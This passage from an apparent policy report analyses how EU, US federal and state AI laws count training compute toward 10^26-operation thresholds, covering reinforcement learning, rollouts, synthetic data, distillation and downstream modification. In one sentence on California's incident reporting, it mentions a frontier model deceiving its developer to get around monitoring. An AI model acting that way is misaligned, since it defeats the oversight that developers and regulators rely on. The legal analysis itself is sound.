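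*Article 52* of the Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting confidential business information. No such list appears to be public yet, so outsiders often can't tell whether a newly released reasoning model is legally new, an update to a model the provider has already reported, or a version of an older model that has until August 2027 to comply.

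## How United States federal rules defined training compute

Between October 2023 and January 2025, the US federal government wrote three definitions of training compute, all with a threshold of 10^26 operations. An executive order left open whether training after pre-training counted. A proposed reporting rule included it but measured each training run separately. An export rule counted all of a model's training and, in some cases, the training of other models. None is in force, though a Senate bill uses much of the executive order's wording.

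### The executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing dual-use foundation models. These are large, broadly trained models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons. Companies had to describe their training plans, their protections for model weights, and their safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

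Until the department set its own technical conditions, the order applied to models trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23.

These thresholds measured a model's training as a whole, but the order didn't define training. Suppose a company used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The natural reading is that both count, since both produced the finished model, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is over the 10^26 threshold. But the company could argue that it had trained the model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then adapted it. The order gave even less guidance on whether to count compute used for rollouts, graders and synthetic data. These gaps made little difference in 2023, when post-training took very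 little compute.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The proposed reporting rule

On 11 September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed replacing the one-time survey with regular reports. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or computing clusters.

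Anyone conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months, would have had to notify the bureau by email every quarter. A notification due on 15 April would have to include everything planned until 15 October. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. A developer with nothing further to report would still have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

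The six-month look-ahead gave the bureau less warning of runs planned at short notice. At half their peak speed, 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days. A company that decided on 20 April to start such a run immediately could finish it in mid-May and wouldn't have to notify the bureau until 15 July.

The regulatory text at the end of the notice defines a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". One example it gives is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique used in fine-tuning. The list of examples is open-ended, so the definition also covers reinforcement learning for reasoning.

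The text doesn't mention rollouts, but they probably count. The threshold applies to the operations a run uses, and a model can't learn from its own attempts without generating them. The same argument covers discarded rollouts and the compute used for grading. The argument is weaker for synthetic data that a developer prepares before the run, because the new model isn't learning anything while another model generates the data.

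The rule counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as the standard formulas do. It also counts "computational operations" generally, giving integer and floating-point operations only as examples. Read literally, this could include integer arithmetic in the programs that a model writes and runs during reinforcement learning, if running them is part of the training run.

The bureau was less consistent about which models it meant. Its explanation refers to training runs for dual-use foundation models, but the regulatory text applies to a run for "any AI model". A large enough run for a weather model would therefore have triggered a notification, even if the model posed no security risk. The bureau left biological models above 10^23 operations for a separate survey.

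### One run or a running total

The executive order applied its threshold to a model, whereas the proposed rule applied it to a training run. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 6 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, which exceeds the order's threshold if the reinforcement learning counts. But neither run exceeds 10^26, so under the plain wording of the proposed rule the developer wouldn't have to report either one.

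The bureau could have argued that pre-training and reinforcement learning together form one process by which the model learns. The definition partly supports this because it treats "training" and "training run" as the same thing and mentions both stages. But the threshold applies to "any" run, and the notice doesn't instruct developers to add runs together. It also doesn't define when one run ends and another begins. A developer that pauses for a month, changes the data and continues from the same weights could claim either one run or two.

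GPT-5 shows why this could matter. If OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, and if Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o is right, then 7 × 10^25 FLOP of post-training would bring the total to 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, though neither stage would have been reportable on its own. Developers also often divide post-training into several stages, which makes any one of them less likely to reach 10^26 FLOP.

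A separate duty to report large computing clusters would have reduced this gap. It applied to anyone who acquired, developed or came to possess a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough connections between its machines. At peak speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. After the owner notified the bureau, the bureau had to ask about all training of dual-use foundation models, including runs below the threshold. But a developer that rented chips from a cloud company might not have had to report the cluster.

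The bureau accepted comments until 11 October 2024 but never issued a final rule, and the executive order that called for the rule was revoked. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still lists the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal.

### The export rule's broader count

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an export rule that required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country, with exceptions for some destinations and companies. The rule classified these weights as 4E091, which covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations. It didn't apply to published weights, and it had a separate test for models that others derived from published weights.

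The rule counted the operations in pre-training and in "any subsequent training", including fine-tuning. The model trained in two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations would therefore have needed a licence. The rule excluded "collection and curation of the input training data", so a developer did not have to count the compute it used to download web pages, remove duplicates or filter out poor text.

Developers had to count the compute from all steps in pre-training and later training, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". The rule's example calculation, for a single layer of a model, gave the familiar formula of 6 × parameters × data. The rule's wording suggests that recomputing intermediate results to save memory wouldn't count, because the training method doesn't require that work.

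If more than 10% of a model's training operations involved unpublished synthetic data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model. *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, omits these requirements and mentions only the exclusion for collecting and curating data, so a company relying on it could have underestimated its total.

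The table compares this with the European Commission's treatment of the same data. The American column assumes that the 10% condition is met.

| Source of the training text | Added to the EU total | Added to the 4E091 total |
|---|---|---|
| Published outputs of another model | Nothing | Nothing |
| Private outputs of an open-weight model | Generating the text | Generating the text |
| Private outputs of a closed model | Generating the text | Generating the text and training the closed model |

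The difference is largest for distillation. In the earlier European example, a small model learned entirely from the private outputs of a parent trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the small model's total was 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the parent's weights were closed, the American rule would have put the total at 2.05 × 10^25, about 40 times as much. A company with a closed model above 10^26 operations could therefore have needed a licence to export a much smaller model distilled from it.

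Under the 10% condition, a small change in training could also raise the total abruptly. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model, and 9% of them involve private text from a closed model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The total is 8 × 10^25, but it would rise to more than 1.3 × 10^26 if the share were 11%.

Splitting the data among several closed models wouldn't necessarily have avoided this. If several of them produced data for more than 10% of the training operations, the developer had to add the training compute of the largest. The rule also prohibited double counting. If one model had helped train two others, and both generated data for a fourth, the first model's training compute counted only once toward the fourth's total.

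These provisions leave some doubt about how to count sampling in reinforcement learning, because rollouts are also unpublished data generated by a model. Multiplying every figure in the earlier worked example by ten gives 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 6 × 10^24 for updates, 8 × 10^24 for sampling and 2 × 10^24 for reference passes. If sampling counts as a step in later training, the total is 1.06 × 10^26 and the weights need a licence. An exporter could reply that updates on the rollouts make up only about 6% of the operations, below the 10% at which generating data starts to count. Leaving out sampling would lower the total to 9.8 × 10^25, and the weights would not need a licence.

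The higher figure seems more consistent with the text, because the instruction to count all steps sets no minimum share and the synthetic-data rule appears intended to add work done by other models to the count. But the bureau never published an interpretation for reinforcement learning.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also limited some fine-tuning relative to a model's original training. Companies approved to run data centres abroad generally couldn't train models covered by 4E091 outside a list of trusted countries without permission, but they could fine-tune such a model there if this took no more than 25% of its original training operations. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the limit would have been 2.5 × 10^25, more than the entire pre-training of most models.

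The 10^26 threshold was meant to rise as published models improved. The rule exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks using the most efficient published methods. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. To give companies certainty, the bureau said this limit shouldn't fall when training methods became more efficient.

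No company ever had to comply with the rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but its main requirements weren't due to apply until 15 May. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

### Federal policy in December 2026

No federal rule now appears to require AI developers to report a model because of its training compute. However, Treasury Department rules that took effect in January 2025 require Americans to report certain investments in Chinese companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10^23 operations, and prohibit some investments when the figure exceeds 10^25. These rules cover investments in Chinese companies, so they don't give the government a general record of large American training runs.

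The Trump administration has relied on voluntary arrangements with developers. In a June 2026 executive order, it asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order doesn't let the government approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the framework uses compute to decide which models to test, or how it would count reinforcement learning.

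The White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies on 29 September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented them as evidence that the administration prefers working with the industry to regulating it. On 3 December, officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

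### How pending bills define their reach

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would bring back a compute threshold. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would cover any AI system "trained using" more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed a covered system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

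Like the executive order, the bill measures the system's training as a whole and doesn't mention post-training. The model trained in two runs of 6 × 10^25 should be covered, because nothing in the bill limits the count to one run. The bill also has no cut-off at release, so reinforcement learning after release should count too.

The bill defines "computing power" to include resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models. The threshold probably doesn't cover everything on that list, because the words "trained using" limit the count to computing that went into training. If it did, answering customers' questions would count, and a dense model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after processing 500 trillion tokens, even if its training had taken a small fraction of that. The definition still helps the case for counting rollouts and graders, because a developer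 has to run models to produce and score the attempts. It could also bring in validation tests that the European Commission would exclude as purely diagnostic.

Congress would have to approve any correction to the threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but the definition would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it and that resolution became law.

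Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by what a system can do and gives no compute figure. The ban would cover a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system would also meet the first test if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A model could therefore fall under the ban because a little more training would bring it to that level, however few operations the training took.

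A capability test avoids having to decide which operations count, but makes it harder for a developer to know before training whether the law will apply. It may also cover more than its sponsors intend. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that Sanders's bill would prohibit. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. It faces "long odds" in the current Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

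*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford think would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The earlier version was H.R. 9925, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026).

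The third proposal, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, set limits on how fast models' capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input, and a limit on it would have to specify whether reinforcement learning and experiments count. Otherwise, companies could stay within the limit by moving work out of pre-training. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

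House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

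## How California, New York and other states define training compute

California, New York and Illinois all count reinforcement learning toward their threshold of 10^26 operations. California wrote the definition in 2025, and the other two states copied it almost word for word. None of the three states has an equivalent of the European Commission's annex, so developers have to decide for themselves how to treat discarded rollouts, synthetic data and failed runs.

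### California's wording

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (California Business and Professions Code, section 22757.11, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack). The total must include compute for the original training run and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

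Under this definition, a developer has to add reinforcement-learning compute to pre-training compute. The 2023 executive order left this open, and the proposed federal reporting rule might have let developers treat reinforcement learning as a separate run. The definition also has no cut-off at release, so reinforcement learning on a model that customers already use should count too.

The phrase "computing for" probably covers more than parameter updates. As with the proposed federal rule, sampling should count whether or not the developer later discards the rollouts, because reinforcement learning requires it. Running a reference model or a grader should count too. In the tenfold version of the worked example, counting sampling alone raises the total from 9.6 × 10^25 operations to 1.04 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

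The phrase might also cover work that the European Commission excludes, such as training a value model. In the example, a value model as large as the main model would add another 6 × 10^24 operations. A developer could argue that these don't count, because the law measures the computing used to train the frontier model and a value model is a different model.

Counting integer operations makes little difference to the total. Programs that a model writes and runs during reinforcement learning do mostly whole-number arithmetic, and running them is arguably computing for reinforcement learning. But if 100,000 processor cores each performed 10 billion integer operations per second for 30 days, the total would be 2.6 × 10^21, less than a hundredth of one percent of the threshold. A bigger uncertainty is that the law doesn't specify whether a multiplication followed by an addition is one operation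 or two. The standard formulas count two, so counting one would halve every total, though a developer would struggle to defend departing from normal practice.

The hardest word to interpret is "material", which the law doesn't define. The law refers to "any" later fine-tuning, and the word "other" suggests that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are material modifications by definition. On that reading, "material" limits only other kinds of changes, such as merging two models or removing part of one. Suppose a model has used 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and its developer then does a small round of reinforcement learning every month, using 4 × 10^23 each time. After a year the total is just over 10^26. The developer might argue that none of the rounds counts because each adds only about 0.4% and so isn't material, but the law's wording makes this argument weak.

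### What the definition leaves open

| Item | California | European Commission's annex and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, including discarded ones | Not mentioned; probably count | Count, by implication |
| Private synthetic data for pre-training | Not mentioned; probably doesn't count | Counts |
| Private synthetic data for fine-tuning | Not mentioned; could count | Counts |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Not mentioned; probably doesn't count | Excluded |
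| Training reward and value models | Not mentioned; could count | Excluded |
| Failed runs and experiments | Not mentioned; probably don't count | Excluded if they help only through what people learn |
| Small later changes | Depends on the meaning of "material" | Count, with no minimum size |
| Estimation method | None specified | Provider's choice, with two methods described |
| Error margin | None | 30% |

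California's treatment of synthetic data may depend on when the developer uses it. Generating text for pre-training is neither part of the original training run in the ordinary sense nor a later modification, but generating text for fine-tuning could count as computing "for" fine-tuning. A developer that used 10^25 operations to write practice problems might therefore have to count those operations if it used the problems in post-training, but not if it mixed them into the pre-training data. Nothing suggests that legislators intended this difference. Because "shall include" normally introduces a minimum, the state could argue that all the data generation counts.

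A company that distils a new model from a larger parent model doesn't modify the parent, so the parent's training doesn't fit any of the listed categories. If the company instead prunes the parent and trains the remaining weights further, the parent is the earlier foundation model and its original training run counts. The European annex leads to the same result in each case.

Abandoned experiments are not part of the run that produced the model, so there is a fairly strong case for not counting their compute. It is less clear how to count a run that crashes and restarts from saved weights. The developer may repeat days of work, and the law doesn't define a training run or specify whether it includes the repeated operations.

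Because of these differences, a company can't simply reuse its European figure in California. Suppose it reports 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to the European Commission, including 1.5 × 10^25 for generating private pre-training text. Its total in California is probably 9.5 × 10^25, below the threshold. A company that trained large value models could have a higher total in California than in Europe.

California also has no rule for choosing between estimates when the hardware and architecture methods put a model on opposite sides of the threshold. A cautious developer would use the higher figure, but the definition doesn't require it.

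California appears not to have issued guidance on any of these points. The California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act* page repeats the definition without worked examples. The transparency reports that developers must publish are unlikely to fill the gap. The New York and Illinois laws, which follow California's template, require these reports to include the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, but not the number of operations. Large developers must also publish safety frameworks explaining how they decide that a modified model needs a new report, but they don't have to explain how they count compute.

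### When a company becomes a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of pre-training. If it plans 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, it already intends to use 1.1 × 10^26 in total.

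If the same company plans only the pre-training and decides on the reinforcement learning six months later, its status changes when it makes that decision. If it never sets a target and keeps training, its status changes when the total passes 10^26. Chip reservations, budgets and internal messages could be evidence of what it intended.

Europe's test depends on what the provider can reasonably foresee, so the company's state of mind matters less than it does in California. A company that thinks it will probably do more reinforcement learning but hasn't committed to it might have to notify the Commission, while in California it could argue that it doesn't yet intend to do more. California also has no equivalent of Europe's two-week notification, so a company can cross the threshold without telling the state.

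The law counts planned training compute when defining a frontier developer, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. This could matter for incident reports. One kind of critical safety incident is a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model did this after 9 × 10^25 operations, in a training run planned to reach 1.2 × 10^26, the company would already be a frontier developer, but the model arguably wouldn't be a frontier model yet.

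California doesn't have the Commission's rule that every version built from one pre-training run is the same model. Suppose a company releases a chat model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, then a reasoning version with a total of 9.5 × 10^25, and later another with a total of 1.05 × 10^26. Only the last appears to be a frontier model, because the earlier versions never received the additional training.

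The $500 million revenue test for *large* frontier developers includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or have the same controlling owner. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue is therefore large if a company with $1 billion in revenue controls it, but not if that company invests in it without gaining control. The test uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes large on 1 January 2027.

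This test determines which duties and penalties apply to a frontier developer, and so how much an accurate compute count matters. A smaller frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report for each new frontier model. A large one must also have a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, including risks from models it uses only internally. In New York and Illinois, the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a company with less revenue that wrongly left rollouts out of its count could break the law without facing those penalties.

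### How California reviews the definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The department should aim to keep the first two definitions at the frontier of AI development and the third limited to well-resourced companies. If federal law adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of California's law allow.

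The department also has to weigh whether a definition can be applied early, is simple, and can be verified by outsiders. Counting only pre-training would do better on all three. A developer can plan a pre-training run in advance, and outsiders can sometimes estimate its compute from the number of parameters and the amount of data. Few developers publish enough to estimate the compute used for rollouts. But a definition that left out reinforcement learning could miss models at the frontier, the law's main concern.

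The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators replaced this power with the department's annual report. They also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. In the law's findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

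The European Commission has more freedom. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado points out that the Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, and that the Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly.

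The department took public comments on the three definitions through an online form until 1 June 2026 and reserved the right to publish them with the senders' names. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. California's register of agency reports showed no filing under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* as of August 2026, and no recommendation appears to have become public since.

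Other parts of the state government have moved faster. On 18 November, the governor released recommendations from the Government Operations Agency for mandatory standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). None of the headline proposals concerns how to count operations, but the agency wants baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature adopted them, a model's exact training compute would matter less, because training only models below 10^26 operations would no longer exempt a company from every safety rule.

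The recommendations also call for independent verification throughout training. Two laws the governor had recently signed could support this. SB 813 covers organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. An auditor with access to token counts and chip logs could check a compute total, which outsiders can't do from a transparency report.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, says California still has choices to make in putting the law into practice, including which companies it should cover. The report argues that these choices will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. New York and Illinois have already copied the definition, so if California alone changed it, developers would no longer have the same definition in all three states.

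### New York's two definitions

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. In that version, a model qualified as a frontier model if it used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. The law also covered some distilled models. According to Maldonado, New York removed the cost requirement and the distillation clause in March 2026 and adopted California's language.

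Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes the original cost figure as a way for the law to cover more than just models above 10^26 operations. Maldonado more accurately calls it a floor, because it narrowed the law by adding a second condition.

The two conditions were close when New York passed the law. At the speed in the European Commission's example, 10^26 operations take about 57 million hours on H100 chips, which costs $114 million at $2 an hour. If the price fell to $1.50, the same training would cost $85 million and the law would no longer cover the model. The cost requirement would therefore have exempted more models as computing became cheaper, unless legislators changed it.

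A cost test also treats reinforcement learning differently from an operation count, because each operation costs more when chips generate rollouts than during pre-training. A developer could exceed $100 million more easily by shifting work into reinforcement learning, but it would still need 10^26 operations.

The replacement text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's definitions almost exactly. It counts compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", and uses the same test of what a developer intends. Like California's law, it has no separate rules for rollouts, synthetic data or estimation errors. The act applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

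A developer's plan to exceed the compute threshold may have more immediate consequences in New York than in California. Once New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. If "develop" includes a run that has just begun, a company that plans to exceed 10^26 operations would have to file before it starts training in New York. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, but doesn't have to include a compute total.

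A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. From 2028, it must produce an annual report with any recommended updates to the law. Unlike California's department, it doesn't have to examine each compute definition separately. The act also has a section on rulemaking authority, which might let the office answer questions about counting compute without waiting for the legislature.

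### Illinois and other states

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill passed although the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model in the same words as California. Its definition of a frontier developer is shorter. It covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using enough computing power to meet the threshold, and omits California's phrase "has used, or intends to use".

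Illinois probably counts a training run's planned total, as California does, because its law refers to initiating training and no run has used 10^26 operations when it begins. A company could argue that it becomes a frontier developer only when its total passes 10^26, but that reading is difficult to reconcile with the reference to initiating training. The Illinois text gives less guidance than California's to a company whose plans change during training.

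Illinois goes further in disclosing which developers it covers. From January 2027, its emergency management agency must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The list will name companies rather than models and won't include compute totals, but outsiders could ask why a company is missing.

The yearly audits that begin in 2028 could provide a more direct check. Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, which could include the records a developer used to decide which of its models are frontier models. But a company that has concluded it never crossed the threshold has no duty to hire an auditor, so the audits can't check that conclusion. Illinois' own reports recommending changes to the law begin in 2029.

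Only California, New York and Illinois appear to have enacted laws of this kind by late October 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report dated 22 October, names only these three states. Virginia enacted SB 384, which orders a study of independent organisations that would verify AI systems, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. It would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation.

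A spending test avoids the question of which operations count, but it covers much smaller models. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, pre-training MiMo-V2.6-Pro would have cost about $17 million, more than three times Michigan's figure for a single model. Its 7.6 × 10^24 operations are about 8% of California's threshold. Xiaomi would also have to meet the $100 million condition. A spending test also raises accounting questions, such as whether the cost of a failed run counts toward the model the company eventually released.

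### Federal attempts to override the state laws

No federal law appears to have displaced the three state laws. The December 2025 executive order against state AI regulation didn't stop Illinois from acting. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

Congress could override these state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This appears to be the Great American AI Act, which, according to Maldonado, defines frontier models the same way California does. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a Senate draft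 that would also override state AI laws and create a duty of care for AI companies.

Each of these states lets a developer comply through a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. New York allows this only for incident reporting. Illinois would accept compliance with a designated standard in place of its act only if the standard also requires independent audits at least as strict as its own. These provisions change how a covered company meets its duties but not the definition of a frontier model.

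Federal pre-emption wouldn't necessarily settle which compute counts. If Congress overrode the state laws but kept California's definition, developers would still have to decide whether to count the compute used for discarded rollouts and synthetic data, and a federal agency or court would have to interpret "material".

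## When another company modifies a model under EU law

A company that trains another company's model further usually takes on none of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission treats the company as a provider only if it changes the model significantly, which the Commission judges mainly by whether the company used more than a third as much compute as the original training. This rule exempts nearly all fine-tuning, but it also means a model can pass 10^25 FLOP without anyone clearly having to assess its risks.

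### The one-third criterion

Under Recital 97 of the Act, modifying or fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new one. The Act doesn't specify when this makes the modifier a provider, so the European Commission borrowed from its general guide to EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. A downstream modifier is anyone who changes the model, other than the original provider or someone acting for it. It becomes the provider of the modified model only if the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. "An indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

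CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's summary, describes significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. The European Commission's less formal *General FAQ* sounds more definite. It says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that used 20% could reasonably rely on that. But the guidelines allow the Commission to treat a smaller modification as significant, and Technology's Legal Edge interprets them as requiring a case-by-case assessment.

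### Why the threshold is relative

The same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on 10^12 new tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP for a dense model with 10^10 parameters and 6 × 10^24 for one with 10^12. A fixed threshold between those figures would cover only the company modifying the larger model, although both companies trained on the same amount of new data. The Commission wants to treat models equally whatever their size. It also argues that a relative threshold shouldn't discourage work on small models, because their threshold is lower but modifying them also takes less compute.

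For ordinary fine-tuning, the number of parameters cancels out, so using a third of the original compute means training on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The threshold therefore depends on how much data the original developer used, and the Commission's argument about parameters doesn't justify this. Two of the Commission's worked estimates are for a model with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens and one with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion. A company that trained either model on 6 trillion more tokens would use 50% of the original compute for the first and 17% for the second. The Commission could argue that a model trained on more data changes less with each new token, but it doesn't do so in the guidelines.

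The draft in the European Commission's April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* used fixed thresholds instead. A modifier would have become a provider of an ordinary general-purpose model at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the draft's threshold for such models. On H100 chips running at half their peak speed and rented at $2 per chip-hour, this training costs less than $4,000. Under the final criterion, a company modifying a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP can use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider, which costs about $3.4 million at the same rates.

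### When the original figure is unknown

If a company that modifies a model can't be expected to know how much compute the original provider used, and can't estimate it, the Commission uses one of the Act's general thresholds instead. The company then compares the compute it used for the modification with a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't.

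| Original model | One third, if known | Fallback, if unknown | Known figure ÷ fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1 |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 90 |
| 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, systemic risk | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 50 |

Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the largest model in the table. That is 0.8% of the model's original training compute, far below the criterion. But if the company doesn't know the original figure, the same modification exceeds the fallback, and the company has to comply with the duties for systemic-risk models.

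A modifier therefore has a strong reason to find out the original model's training compute, but the original provider may have no duty to disclose it. The Commission's FAQ lists computing resources in the documentation that providers keep for the authorities, but not in what they must give to companies that build on their models.

Training compute is easy to estimate for an open-weight model if the developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens. For closed models, a modifier would have to rely on outside estimates, such as Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4. Even if the true figure were a third of that, the threshold would be about 17 times the fallback. The guidelines don't specify whether such a rough estimate is acceptable.

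The modifier also has to know whether the original model has systemic risk, because that determines which fallback applies, and one is a hundred times the other. The modifier could check the Commission's list of systemic-risk models if it were public.

### What the modifier has to do

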